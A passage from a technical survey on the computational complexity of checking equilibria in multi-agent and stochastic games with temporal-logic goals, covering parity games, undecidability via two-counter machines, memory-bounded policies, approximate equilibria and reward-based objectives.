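The usual choice is a deterministic parity automaton. Each of its states has a whole number called a priority, and a run satisfies the formula if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. For G(sent → F received), two states are enough. The automaton is in the priority 0 state when no message is outstanding and in the priority 1 state when one is. If every message eventually arrives, the automaton keeps returning to priority 0 and accepts the run. Otherwise, it stays at priority 1 from some point on and rejects the run.

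Combining such an automaton with a game between two opponents gives a parity game. In the standard version, the players move one at a time on a finite graph. One wins if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even, and the other wins if it is odd. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) reduces equilibrium checking for games without chance to solving a collection of parity games, and implements the method in a tool called EVE.

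### Equilibria and punishment

Parity games matter for equilibria because agents can sustain an equilibrium by threatening to punish anyone who deviates. In a run of a game without chance, some agents, the losers, may fail to achieve their goals. A loser could leave the run at any point by choosing a different action. If the other agents can jointly prevent each loser that leaves from ever reaching its goal, wherever its action leads, then the run is the outcome of an equilibrium. The agents can all adopt the policy "follow the run, and if anyone leaves it, prevent that agent's goal from then on", so no loser gains by leaving.

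Suppose a loser can at some point move to a state from which the others cannot prevent its goal. Whatever they plan to do there, the loser has a policy that succeeds against it, so it gains by leaving the run, and the run is not an equilibrium outcome. Agents that already achieve their goals have nothing to gain by deviating, so no threats are needed to deter them. To find equilibria, an algorithm therefore needs information only about where the others can punish each loser. It can compute this by solving a two-sided game between the loser and a coalition of all the other agents.

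The threats work only if the other agents can tell who deviated. In the Markov games that Gutierrez and colleagues define, a policy depends on the sequence of past states, so the agents must be able to infer enough about past actions from those states to identify who deviated.

With chance and randomised policies, punishing an agent may also require unlimited memory. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman described an example in which a runner hides from a guard who has one snowball. In each round, the runner waits or runs, and the guard throws or holds. If the runner runs, they get home if the guard holds but never get home if the guard throws. If the guard throws while the runner waits, the snowball is gone and the runner can walk home. The guard wants to keep the runner's probability of getting home below 1.

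A guard with finite memory cannot do this, because its behaviour eventually repeats for as long as the runner waits. If the repeating part includes a chance of throwing, the guard almost surely throws at some point, and the runner only has to wait for that. If it doesn't, the runner can wait until the repeating part begins and then run. The guard succeeds by throwing with probability 1/4 in the first round, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1/2, so a runner who waits forever stays stuck with probability at least 1/2, while a runner who runs in any round has some chance of being hit. This policy requires the guard to count rounds without limit.

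### The algorithm for Markov games

Gutierrez and colleagues' 2021 algorithm decides E-Nash for Markov games in which each agent's goal is to satisfy an LTL formula with probability 1. The algorithm has five steps.

1. Translate every agent's goal, and the property φ that the verifier is interested in, into deterministic parity automata.
2. Build a product game. Each of its states records the state of the original game and the current state of every automaton.
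3. Choose a set of agents to be the winners. With $n$ agents there are $2^n$ such sets, and the algorithm tries them all.
4. For each remaining agent, compute the states in which the others can stop its goal from holding almost surely. Delete all other states. Delete also every joint action from which this agent, by changing its own part, could reach a deleted state.
5. Treat all the agents as one, and decide whether this single agent has a policy in the remaining game that makes φ and every winner's goal hold almost surely. If it does for some set of winners, the answer to E-Nash is yes.

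For A-Nash, the last step instead searches for a counterexample, a policy under which φ fails with positive probability. The algorithm returns no if it finds one.

The sender and receiver with three blocks illustrate both cases. Suppose first that both agents must win, so there are no losers and the algorithm deletes nothing. A single agent controlling both can always communicate, which delivers the data almost surely, so the answer to E-Nash for F delivered is yes.

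Suppose instead that neither agent is to win. Each agent can punish the other by idling forever. This works in $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ but not in $s_3$, where the data has already arrived, so the algorithm deletes $s_3$. In $s_2$ it keeps only the joint action "both idle", because if either agent communicates, the other can complete the transfer by communicating too. No run of the remaining game delivers the data, so an equilibrium without delivery exists and the answer to A-Nash is no.

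The fourth step is too strict when a losing agent's outcome depends partly on chance. One counterexample is a game with one agent and one available action, which leads with probability 1/2 to a state where the goal holds and otherwise to a state where it fails forever. The agent has only one policy, so that policy is trivially an equilibrium. But the algorithm deletes the successful state because nobody can punish the agent there, and this also removes the only action. It then reports that the game has no equilibrium. The proof wrongly treats a positive probability of escaping punishment as a guarantee of success with probability one.

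As written, the algorithm can therefore miss equilibria in such games, so a "no" to E-Nash or a "yes" to A-Nash is unreliable. Gutierrez and colleagues also list the existence of an equilibrium in Markov games as an open problem, although it is a special case of E-Nash.

The gap looks repairable. The algorithm could keep a joint action if, whatever the loser does instead, there is at least one possible next state in which the loser can still be punished. The last step would then require each loser to fail with positive probability on runs that use only these joint actions. This repair covers equilibria in which agents randomise only after somebody deviates, and it keeps the running time doubly exponential. Equilibria that depend on randomising earlier, as the snowball guard does, need a further argument. The lower bounds and the membership result don't depend on the faulty step.

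### The matching lower bound

The lower bound already holds for games with one agent. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis proved in 1995 that it is 2EXPTIME-complete to decide whether the agent in a Markov decision process has a policy under which a given LTL formula holds almost surely.

Randomness has the same effect here as the opponent in synthesis. Suppose that random draws determine which badges the gate reads and which one it must give an answer about. Every finite sequence of badges has positive probability, so a gate that gives the wrong answer after even one sequence does not succeed with probability 1. The gate must therefore handle everything a hostile environment could do in finitely many rounds.

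Gutierrez and colleagues reduce this one-agent problem to E-Nash by giving the agent a goal that is always true. The agent then never has a reason to change its policy, so every policy is an equilibrium. Asking whether some equilibrium satisfies φ is therefore the same as asking whether some policy does. A-Nash is hard for a similar reason, since it amounts to asking whether any policy makes φ fail with positive probability.

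The hardness proof for membership adds a starting state with two actions. One leads to a dead end where the agent's goal fails forever, and the other leads into the decision process, where the agent achieves its goal if φ holds. The joint policy to be checked takes the agent to the dead end. It is an equilibrium exactly if no policy in the decision process makes φ hold almost surely, so checking this simple policy is as hard as solving the whole process.

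These results do not depend on any unproved assumption. They also show that checking can take doubly exponential time even with a single agent, and therefore without conflict between agents, if the formula is long enough and the system involves randomness.

### Where the time goes

The different parts of the input affect the algorithm very differently.

| What grows | Effect |
|---|---|
| The game grows from 100 to 1,000 states | The product game has at most ten times as many states |
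| The number of agents grows from 10 to 20 | The sets of winners grow from 1,024 to 1,048,576 |
| The badges in one goal grow from five to six bits | The automaton grows from at least 4.3 billion states to at least $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ |

The first row assumes that the input lists the game's states one by one. If the input is a short program for each agent, the joint state space can be exponential in the length of the input. This growth is smaller than a double exponential, so E-Nash stays in the same complexity class for iterated Boolean games, which are described by a short list of variables.

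The sizes of the automata also multiply in the product game. If three agents each have a separate five-bit gate goal, the game can contain $(2^{32})^3 = 2^{96}$ combinations of automaton states, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$. The number of priorities grows more slowly than the number of states, at most exponentially in the length of the formula. The method that Gutierrez and colleagues use for the punishment games takes time polynomial in the number of states but exponential in the number of priorities, so doubly exponentially many priorities would have made their bound triply exponential.

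Brice provides further evidence that the LTL formulas cause the blow-up. When the input gives the goals directly as parity conditions, with no LTL to translate, a related problem about another kind of equilibrium is PSPACE-complete. Brice also shows that this problem becomes much more tractable if the number of agents and the number of priorities are both fixed. Designers can often avoid the blow-up by writing goals in a language that takes less computation to check, and many ordinary LTL formulas have small automata anyway. For example, G(sent → F received) has a two-state automaton.

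### Faster algorithms for parity games

The algorithm spends part of its time solving parity games. *Lasso Games* (2026) notes that deciding who wins a parity game without chance is in both NP and coNP, so either answer has a proof that an algorithm can check quickly. The proof is the winner's policy, which can always be stationary, so it lists one move for each position the winner controls. A problem in both classes cannot be NP-complete unless NP equals coNP, which most researchers doubt.

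In 2017, Calude and colleagues found a quasi-polynomial algorithm for parity games. Quasi-polynomial running times, such as $n^{\log_2 n}$, lie between polynomial and exponential. For a game with $n = 1{,}000$ positions, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$ steps, compared with about $10^{301}$ for $2^n$.

*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* (2026) achieves quasi-polynomial time by a different method, which also applies to turn-based games with chance. Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), Fortnow's catalogue of the results in theoretical computer science, lists quasi-polynomial algorithms for parity games and two related kinds of game.

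A result from late November 2026 may lead to further progress. Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* describes OpenAI's strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the problem of optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The number of arithmetic operations in a strongly polynomial algorithm is bounded by a polynomial in the number of variables and constraints, however many digits the coefficients have. Sven Schewe showed in 2009 how to translate parity games into linear programs, but the coefficients can have exponentially many digits. Even a few operations on such numbers may take exponential time, so the new algorithm doesn't by itself put parity games in P. It would if its operations could be carried out in polynomial time on the coefficients that Schewe's translation produces.

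Checking equilibria with LTL goals will still take doubly exponential time, whether or not parity games can be solved in polynomial time. A polynomial algorithm for parity games would still have to run on a product game with doubly exponentially many states, and the lower bound applies to every method, including those that don't use parity games.

### What chance changes

The table compares games without chance, in which agents use deterministic policies, with the Markov games of Gutierrez and colleagues.

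| Problem | Without chance | Markov games, almost-sure goals |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| E-Nash | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| A-Nash | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

E-Nash and A-Nash already involve an opponent, the coalition that punishes a deviating agent, so the algorithm needs deterministic automata with or without chance. Once it has built them, random transitions do not add another exponential to the running time, even though the agents can now randomise and may need unlimited memory.

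Membership is different because, without chance, the deviating agent faces no opponent. The other agents' policies are fixed, so the agent in effect picks a single run, which a nondeterministic automaton can check by guessing. In a Markov game, a deviation leads to many possible runs, and the goal has to hold on almost all of them. A nondeterministic automaton would have to guess before the random outcome is known, and its guess would be wrong for some outcomes. The verifier therefore needs the larger deterministic automaton in the worst case.

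This removes an advantage of systems without chance. There, deciding whether any suitable equilibrium exists takes doubly exponential time, but a designer who already has a candidate joint policy can use polynomial memory to check whether it is an equilibrium. In Markov games with LTL goals, the two tasks are equally hard in the worst case. Checking only whether the given joint policy satisfies φ almost surely remains in PSPACE, so the extra time comes from checking whether an agent could do better by changing its policy.

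Chance adds this little complexity to E-Nash and A-Nash partly because the goals are almost-sure goals. In a finite game, whether an agent can achieve such a goal depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. The answers for the sender and receiver are therefore the same whether the network loses 10 per cent of blocks or 90 per cent. The exact probabilities do matter if an agent counts any rise in its chance of success as a gain.

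Solving a single two-sided game remains manageable even then. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) considers the highest probability with which one side can guarantee a parity goal. Deciding whether this probability lies above one threshold or below a slightly lower one is in both NP and coNP, like solving a parity game without chance. An equilibrium with several agents is harder because one joint policy must meet all the agents' probability requirements at once.

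## When does chance make equilibrium checking undecidable?

The doubly exponential algorithm for Markov games works for agents whose only goal is to succeed with probability one. Many agents, including most that reinforcement learning produces, instead try to maximise their probability of success. If such agents can use unlimited memory, the E-Nash problem (whether some equilibrium has a given property) becomes undecidable. It becomes decidable again if the agents' memory has a fixed limit or, in games that are certain to end, if approximate answers are acceptable.

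In *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals*, Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) study agents that maximise the probability of satisfying an LTL goal. The agents use deterministic policies, so all chance comes from the environment. The property the verifier checks must still hold almost surely in the equilibrium.

Suppose the sender and receiver have the goal "delivery within ten rounds". With a loss rate of 0.1, no joint policy achieves this with probability above about 0.995. Under almost-sure goals, neither agent can gain by changing its policy, so every joint policy is an equilibrium, even one in which both agents choose by coin toss and succeed 7 per cent of the time. That policy is not an equilibrium if the agents maximise their probability of success, because one of them can raise that probability to about 41 per cent by communicating in every round.

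### How memory creates new equilibria

Hyland and colleagues illustrate the effect of memory with a two-agent game that starts in a state $s_0$, where each agent plays $a$ or $b$.

- If both play $a$, the game stays in $s_0$.
- If only one plays $b$, the game moves to $s_1$ or $s_2$, depending on which agent it was. It stays there unless the first agent plays a third action, $c$, which leads to a dead end.
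- If both play $b$, the game moves to $s_1$, $s_2$ or $s_3$ with probability 1/3 each. From $s_3$ it returns to $s_0$.

The first agent succeeds if the game visits $s_3$ at some point or never enters $s_1$ or $s_2$. The second agent succeeds if the game ends up staying in $s_1$ or $s_2$ forever. It also succeeds if the game moves to $s_3$ in the first round and never enters $s_1$ or $s_2$.

In one stationary equilibrium, both agents always play $a$, and the first agent threatens to play $c$ if the game enters $s_1$ or $s_2$. The first agent succeeds with probability 1 and the second with probability 0. In another, both always play $b$ in $s_0$, and the first agent plays $c$ in $s_1$ and $s_2$. The first agent then succeeds with probability 1/3, and the second still succeeds with probability 0 because the game eventually reaches the dead end.

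Now suppose that both agents play $b$ in the first round and, if the game returns from $s_3$, play $a$ from then on. The first agent still plays $c$ in $s_1$ and $s_2$. With probability 1/3 the game passes through $s_3$ and both agents succeed; otherwise both fail. Neither agent can do better by changing strategy alone, since playing $a$ in the first round sends the game straight to $s_1$ or $s_2$. The strategies therefore form an equilibrium, and each agent has to remember only whether the game has visited $s_3$.

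Hyland and colleagues count only two stationary equilibria, but there are others. Playing $c$ neither helps nor harms the first agent, so both agents playing $b$ while the first never plays $c$ is also an equilibrium. The second agent then succeeds almost surely. Memory therefore doesn't lead to the best outcome for the second agent in this game, but it does make it possible to leave $s_0$ and later stay there forever. No deterministic stationary policy can do this, because it always plays the same action in $s_0$.

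One bit of memory is enough here. In other games an equilibrium may need more bits, or a counter that grows forever, so a verifier that tries larger and larger memories may have no way to determine when to stop.

### Building a computer out of a game

The undecidability proof shows that an algorithm for E-Nash could also decide whether any given computer program eventually halts, which is impossible. It uses a very simple computer called a two-counter machine. The machine has two counters, each holding a whole number that starts at zero, and a numbered list of instructions. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, or test whether a counter is zero and subtract 1 if it is not, or halt. For example, these three instructions move the contents of counter 2 into counter 1:

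1. If counter 2 is zero, go to 3. Otherwise subtract 1 from it and go to 2.
2. Add 1 to counter 1 and go to 1.
3. Halt.

Two-counter machines can carry out any computation, though very slowly, so no algorithm can decide for all of them whether they halt.

One agent in the game, the operator, simulates the machine, and several others, the checkers, make sure the simulation is correct. The arithmetic is clearest in an earlier version from *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2011).

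The game represents each counter's value as a probability. At each simulated instruction, the game moves on to the next instruction with probability 1/2. Otherwise it tests one of the two counters and then ends. In the test, the operator shows the counter's value by going round a loop that many times. Each pass ends the game with probability 1/2, so the operator completes $i$ passes with probability $c = 1/2^i$. For example, a counter at 3 corresponds to $c = 1/8$.

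Two checkers, A and B, watch the counter. How a test ends determines which of them succeeds, and their chances of success add up to 1/2. Before each instruction they watch, A can quit and succeed with probability 1/3, and B can quit and succeed with probability 1/6. So A continues only if its chance of succeeding by continuing is at least 1/3, and B only if its chance is at least 1/6. Since the two chances add up to 1/2, both continue only if A's chance is exactly 1/3.

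**Comparing two steps.** A's chance depends on the value that the operator would show now, $c$, and the value it would show after the next instruction, $c'$. If the next instruction adds 1 to the counter, A succeeds in one of these two tests with probability

$$\frac14\left(1 - \frac{c}{4}\right) + \frac{c'}{8}.$$

The game gets past both steps with probability 1/4, and A's chance from there must again be 1/3, which contributes 1/12. The two tests must therefore contribute $1/3 - 1/12 = 1/4$, which happens only if $c' = c/2$. This means the operator must go round the loop exactly once more than before.

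Suppose the counter should go from 3 to 4. If the operator leaves it at 3, A's chance rises by 1/128 and B's falls by the same amount, so B quits. If the operator raises it to 5, A's chance falls by 1/256, so A quits. The operator can't make up for an error later, because the checkers watch the later steps the same way.

The checkers also catch a wrong choice of instruction. Subtracting 1 requires $c' = 2c$. If the counter is already at zero, $c$ is 1, and the operator would have to get through the loop with probability 2, which is impossible. The values also fail to match if the operator treats a nonzero counter as zero.

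**Halting.** The operator succeeds if the game ends in a test, and fails if a checker quits or the machine halts. If the machine runs forever, the operator can simulate it correctly. No checker then gains by quitting, and the game almost surely ends in a test, so the operator succeeds almost surely in some equilibrium. If the machine halts after $N$ steps, a correct simulation reaches the halt instruction with probability $1/2^N$, and an incorrect one gives some checker a reason to quit, so the operator cannot succeed almost surely in any equilibrium.

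The answer to E-Nash is therefore yes exactly when the machine never halts. If the machine halts after 1,000 steps, the operator fails with a probability of only $1/2^{1000}$, but even that makes the answer no.

Equilibria always exist in these turn-based games, but it is undecidable whether there is one in which the operator succeeds almost surely. As Ummels and Wojtczak point out, an algorithm cannot even confirm every "yes" answer, because no procedure can confirm that a machine runs forever in every case where it does.

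### How many agents does the proof need?

Ummels and Wojtczak use eight checkers, four for each of the two counters, with two of the four checking odd-numbered steps and two checking even-numbered steps. With the operator added, their proof for deterministic policies uses nine agents. For randomised policies they split the operator's job between two agents, which brings the total to ten. In 2015 Das and colleagues claimed a proof with five agents, but Hyland and colleagues report problems with it.

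The three agents in Hyland and colleagues' own proof are the operator and a single pair of checkers. They use halves to encode the first counter and thirds to encode the second, apparently so that an error in one cannot cancel an error in the other. A must succeed with probability exactly 1/2 at every step.

The published argument has a gap. A succeeds only if it meets both its goal for odd steps and its goal for even steps, but quitting can satisfy only the goal for the current step. From the second step on, A has goals of both kinds outstanding, so it would certainly fail if it quit and has no reason to do so even if the operator cheats. The same applies to B. Ummels and Wojtczak avoid this problem by having different agents check odd and even steps. The operator's goal also needs correcting, because Hyland and colleagues define it only as never reaching the halt instruction, which is also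 true if a checker quits. The proof with nine agents still shows that E-Nash is undecidable, but the claim that three are enough needs a repaired proof.

Three agents are enough for undecidability in a different setting, where agents move simultaneously and use randomised policies. *Stochastic Equilibria under Imprecise Deviations in Terminal-Reward Concurrent Games* (2016) reports that even the existence of an equilibrium is undecidable for three such agents if their policies do not observe the other agents' actions. The environment in these games is deterministic, so all the chance comes from the agents. In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games* (2011), Ummels and Wojtczak prove that when agents move simultaneously and maximise their long-run average reward, the existence of an equilibrium is undecidable for randomised policies but decidable for deterministic ones.

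Making only the environment or only the policies deterministic is not enough in general to make equilibrium checking decidable. For games that give a reward when they end, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026), in *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games*, note that unless the policies have limited memory, the problem is known to be decidable only if both the environment and the policies are deterministic.

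### Limiting the agents' memory

Hyland and colleagues also study three restricted kinds of policy: stationary, size-bounded and myopic. A size-bounded policy has at most $|S|^k$ internal states, where $|S|$ is the number of states in the game and $k$ is fixed. A myopic policy can depend on the full history of states, but not on the actions the other agents chose.

| Policies allowed | E-Nash | Membership |
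|---|---|---|
| General | Undecidable | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Myopic | Undecidable | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Size-bounded | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Stationary | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Restricting players to myopic policies doesn't make equilibrium checking decidable. The operator and the checkers can simulate the machine using only the visited states, without seeing one another's actions.

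Bounding the memory makes E-Nash decidable because it leaves finitely many deterministic policies. In a game with 100 states and three actions, an agent has $3^{100}$, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$, deterministic stationary policies. An algorithm can check every joint policy while storing only a few at a time. For each joint policy, it computes every agent's chance of success and checks whether the agent could raise that chance by switching to another policy. The two-counter construction fails with bounded memory because the operator cannot store counter values of unlimited size.

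Membership, the problem of checking whether a given joint policy is an equilibrium, is decidable in every row. Once the other agents' policies are fixed and have finite memory, the remaining agent faces a Markov decision process, and an algorithm can compute its highest possible chance of success. However, no algorithm can always determine whether a suitable equilibrium exists.

The verifier needs a specific limit on the agents' memory, because the problem is still undecidable if the memory is only known to be finite. Ummels and Wojtczak proved this using games with 14 agents, or 13 if the policies are deterministic. They also found a game in which a chosen agent succeeds almost surely in some equilibrium but has no chance of success in any finite-memory equilibrium. The game simulates a machine that adds 1 to a counter forever, so the operator has to remember larger and larger numbers.

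Real agents have limited memory, but the verifier has to choose the right limit. In Hyland and colleagues' restricted games, the limit also applies to an agent that deviates. Suppose a robot in a corridor has the goal of visiting both the room on the left and the room on the right, returning to the corridor after each visit. A deterministic stationary policy always turns the same way, so it never visits both rooms. Since all such policies fail, the robot can't do better by switching between them, and each one is an equilibrium. A verifier that assumes stationary policies would conclude that the robot never visits both rooms, but a robot with one bit of memory can. Henzinger and Thejaswini make a similar objection to stationary policies in robotics, and note that adding the memory to the states of the game makes the game much larger.

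A larger memory limit is safer but takes more computation to check. A recurrent network with 1,000 bits of memory can have $2^{1000}$ internal states. For a game with 100 states, a limit of $100^k$ covers all of them only if $k$ is at least 151.

### Randomised stationary policies

If stationary policies can be randomised, there are infinitely many of them, but the problem is still decidable. Ummels and Wojtczak showed that it is in PSPACE by treating the unknown probabilities as variables. For example, if the sender communicates with probability $x$ and the receiver with probability $y$, both communicate in the same round with probability $xy$. The equilibrium conditions are also polynomial equations and inequalities in the agents' probabilities, and algorithms can decide whether such a system has a real solution.

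Hansen and Sølvsten (2020), in *∃R-Completeness of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, proved that deciding whether a game has a stationary Nash equilibrium with certain required payoffs is ∃R-complete, which means it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The class ∃R contains NP and is contained in PSPACE. Their result already holds for seven agents that take turns in a game that never returns to an earlier state. An algorithm can quickly find some equilibrium of such a game by working backwards from the end, so the difficulty comes from the required payoffs. Games that can return to earlier states may have no stationary equilibrium, and deciding whether one exists is also ∃R-complete.

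The exact probabilities can be awkward to compute with. Ummels and Wojtczak built a four-agent game with a parameter $p$ in which one agent has to succeed almost surely. Another agent's highest possible chance of success in a stationary equilibrium is then $\sqrt{p}$, which is irrational for $p = 1/2$. *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games* (Asadi, Brice and Thejaswini, 2025) describes a five-agent game in which an exact equilibrium requires doubly exponentially small probabilities.

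### Approximate equilibria

An agent is unlikely to change its policy for a gain of $1/2^{1000}$, so Asadi and colleagues allow a small error ε. Their algorithm must answer yes if an exact equilibrium with the required payoffs exists, and no if there isn't even an ε-Nash equilibrium whose payoffs are within ε of the requirements. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable.

For randomised stationary policies in turn-based games, the algorithm guesses a joint policy and checks whether any agent could gain more than ε. It writes tiny probabilities as floating-point numbers because a number like $2^{-2^{20}}$ takes about a million binary digits to write out in full, but its exponent takes only 21. The approximate problem is still NP-hard. Asadi and colleagues place it in the class of problems that an NP algorithm can solve with calls to a solver for NP problems. This class is contained in PSPACE.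 *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, from November 2026, applies newer techniques to the same problem.

Henzinger and Thejaswini removed the limit on memory in July 2026, but only for stopping games, which almost surely end whatever the agents do. The exact problem is undecidable even for stopping games with ten agents. Their algorithm solves the approximate version in exponential time, and they prove that this version is PSPACE-hard. Both results also hold for deterministic policies.

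The algorithm relies on a stopping game being unlikely to last very long. After enough rounds, the game is so unlikely to still be going that the agents can switch to stationary policies with almost no effect on anyone's payoff. The algorithm works backwards from that point. For each state, it stores only the possible combinations of payoffs and how much each agent could get by deviating, all rounded to a grid, rather than the policies themselves.

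The number of rounds that suffices can still be very large. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the smallest transition probability is 1/2 and ε is 0.01, Henzinger and Thejaswini's bound is about 1,050 rounds for a game with five non-final states and about 140 million for one with 20.

This is consistent with the two-counter proof. If the machine halts after 1,000 steps, the operator can simulate it correctly and fail with probability only $1/2^{1000}$, so the game has an approximate equilibrium that meets the requirement but no exact one. An approximate algorithm may then answer either yes or no, so its answer can't be used to decide whether the machine halts.

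The sender and receiver game is not a stopping game, because both agents can idle forever. A designer could make it one by adding a small chance in each round that the connection closes permanently, but that would change the game. For example, delivery would no longer be almost sure.

### What the proofs leave open

None of these undecidability proofs covers games with two agents, such as the sender and receiver game. Ummels and Wojtczak left the two-agent case open and thought it plausible that the problem is decidable. It is decidable when the agents' goals are exactly opposed, because it then reduces to finding the highest probability of success that each agent can guarantee. The problem is still open for agents whose goals partly overlap, such as a buyer and a seller.

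The proofs also need agents whose chance of success is strictly between 0 and 1, such as the checkers, whose chances are 1/3 and 1/6. Ummels and Wojtczak showed that the problem becomes decidable if the verifier considers only equilibria in which each agent almost surely succeeds or almost surely fails, and specifies which agents succeed. If the goals are parity conditions with a fixed number of priorities, the problem can then be solved in polynomial time. A designer can therefore check whether there is an equilibrium in which every agent almost surely succeeds, even if the agents maximise their probability of success and have unlimited memory.

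## How does the way preferences are expressed change the difficulty?

Changing how the agents' preferences are expressed can reduce the complexity of equilibrium checking from doubly exponential time to NP. In games without chance, restricted logical goals and long-run average rewards are both much easier to check than full LTL goals. Checking again takes doubly exponential time if an LTL goal is combined with a reward, or if the game involves chance and the property to be checked is an arbitrary LTL formula.

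### Rewards and logical goals

Reinforcement learning expresses preferences as rewards, whereas verification usually expresses them as logical goals. For the sender and receiver, the logical goal is F delivered. The matching reward is 1 in the round when the last block arrives and 0 in all others. The formula cannot express that earlier delivery is better. A discounted reward can, but it cannot make delivery a strict requirement, because the agents will accept a lower chance of delivery if it is sufficiently faster.

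Suppose the pair can also choose a fast link, which delivers all three blocks in one round but has a 5 per cent chance of closing the connection for good. The expected discounted reward is 0.95 on the fast link and, if $\gamma = 0.9$, about 0.76 on the ordinary link. Agents trained on this reward therefore choose the fast link and fail to deliver 5 per cent of the time. Only the ordinary link satisfies the goal that F delivered holds almost surely. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 increases the ordinary link's value to 0.97, so the agents choose it instead. But if the fast link fails only once in 1,000 uses, even $\gamma = 0.999$ is too low to make them choose the ordinary link. Whatever the discount factor, the agents will accept a risk of permanent failure if it is small enough.

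Several learning methods translate LTL formulas into rewards with adjustable parameters of this kind. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) points out that their optimal policies are guaranteed to match the formula only in a limit that the parameters never reach. It also cites a proof by Yang, Littman and Carbin that, with a limited number of samples, a learning algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy with high probability only if a fixed number of steps always settles whether the formula holds. "Delivery within ten rounds" meets this condition, but F delivered does not. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) conjectures that the relaxed versions are learnable at any fixed parameter setting, as discounted rewards are.

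*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) instead changes the logic by discounting its temporal operators. Small errors in the estimated transition probabilities then have little effect, which makes learning possible, but an optimal policy may need infinite memory. If all operators share one discount factor, finite memory is enough, and a small state machine can generate rewards that match the formula.

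Average rewards fit logical goals better. If the pair earn a reward of 1 in every round after delivery, their expected long-run average equals the probability of delivery, which is 1 on the ordinary link and 0.95 on the fast one. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives a general translation from LTL goals to average rewards that preserves optimality for a single agent. However, a long-run average ignores any finite delay, so it gives the agents no more incentive to deliver quickly than the formula does.

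### Restricted logical goals

The simplest restricted goals have the form G p, where p describes a single round, as in "no collision". For iterated Boolean games in which every agent has such a goal, Wooldridge and colleagues report that E-Nash is PSPACE-complete. The algorithm only has to track whether p has failed, so it needs no large automaton. The other agents can punish a deviator by making p fail in one round. Most of the remaining difficulty comes from the property being checked, which can still be any LTL formula.

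A larger class is GR(1), short for "general reactivity of rank 1". Its formulas have the form

$$(\mathrm{GF}\,\psi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \mathrm{GF}\,\psi_m) \rightarrow (\mathrm{GF}\,\theta_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \mathrm{GF}\,\theta_n),$$

where GF means "infinitely often" and each $\psi_i$ and $\theta_j$ describes a single state. For example, a server's goal might be that if the network is up infinitely often, its inbox is empty infinitely often. For the sender and receiver, GF delivered is equivalent to F delivered, because the game stays in its final state once the data has arrived. A GR(1) formula cannot directly forbid a single collision, since it ignores anything that happens only finitely often. A designer can get around this by adding a flag to the state that stays on after a collision, and requiring the flag to be off infinitely often.

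Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, replace the automaton for each GR(1) goal with two counters. The first advances when $\psi_1$ holds, then when $\psi_2$ holds, and so on, and returns to zero after $\psi_m$. The second does the same for the $\theta_j$. A counter returns to zero infinitely often exactly when each of its conditions holds infinitely often. Together the counters have only $(m+1)(n+1)$ settings, so the algorithm can compute in polynomial time the states from which the other agents can punish a given agent.

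With GR(1) goals and an LTL property, E-Nash is PSPACE-complete, because the algorithm still has to model-check the property. If the property is also in GR(1), the problem is fixed-parameter tractable, with a running time that is polynomial in the size of the game and the formulas and exponential only in the number of agents. In a game with 1,000 states, where each goal and the property have one condition on either side of the implication, the last step of the algorithm searches up to 256,000 states for three agents and about 4.2 billion for ten. The algorithm may have to repeat this search for every possible set of winners.

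### Long-run average rewards

An agent with an average-reward goal, also known as a mean-payoff goal, maximises

$$\liminf_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is its reward in round $t$. The lower limit covers runs whose average never settles down.

Checking equilibria is easier here because optimal punishment needs no memory. For each agent and state, the algorithm computes the highest average the agent can secure when the others work against it. It then guesses a threshold for each agent and deletes every joint action from which an agent could deviate and secure more than its threshold. Finally, it uses a linear program to look for a cycle in what remains that gives each agent at least its threshold. The program has one variable per transition, for the number of times the cycle uses it, and its constraints require the cycle to enter each state as often as it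 leaves it.

With deterministic policies, the problem is NP-complete for payoffs within set limits or a GR(1) property, and PSPACE-complete for an LTL property.

### Combining a logical goal with a reward

Many agents have requirements that no reward should override. Gutierrez, Murano and colleagues (2020), in *Equilibria for Games with Combined Qualitative and Quantitative Objectives*, give the example of warehouse robots that each have the goal

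$$\mathrm{G}\,\neg crash \;\wedge\; \mathrm{G}\bigl(load \rightarrow \mathrm{X}(\neg load \;\mathrm{U}\; exit)\bigr).$$

A robot must never crash, and after loading an item it must reach the exit before it loads again. It prefers any run that meets this goal to any run that fails it, however often it loads. Between two runs that both meet the goal or both fail it, it prefers the one with more visits to its loading point per round. In a two-robot layout, one equilibrium has each robot completing a trip every six rounds, so its average reward is 1/6.

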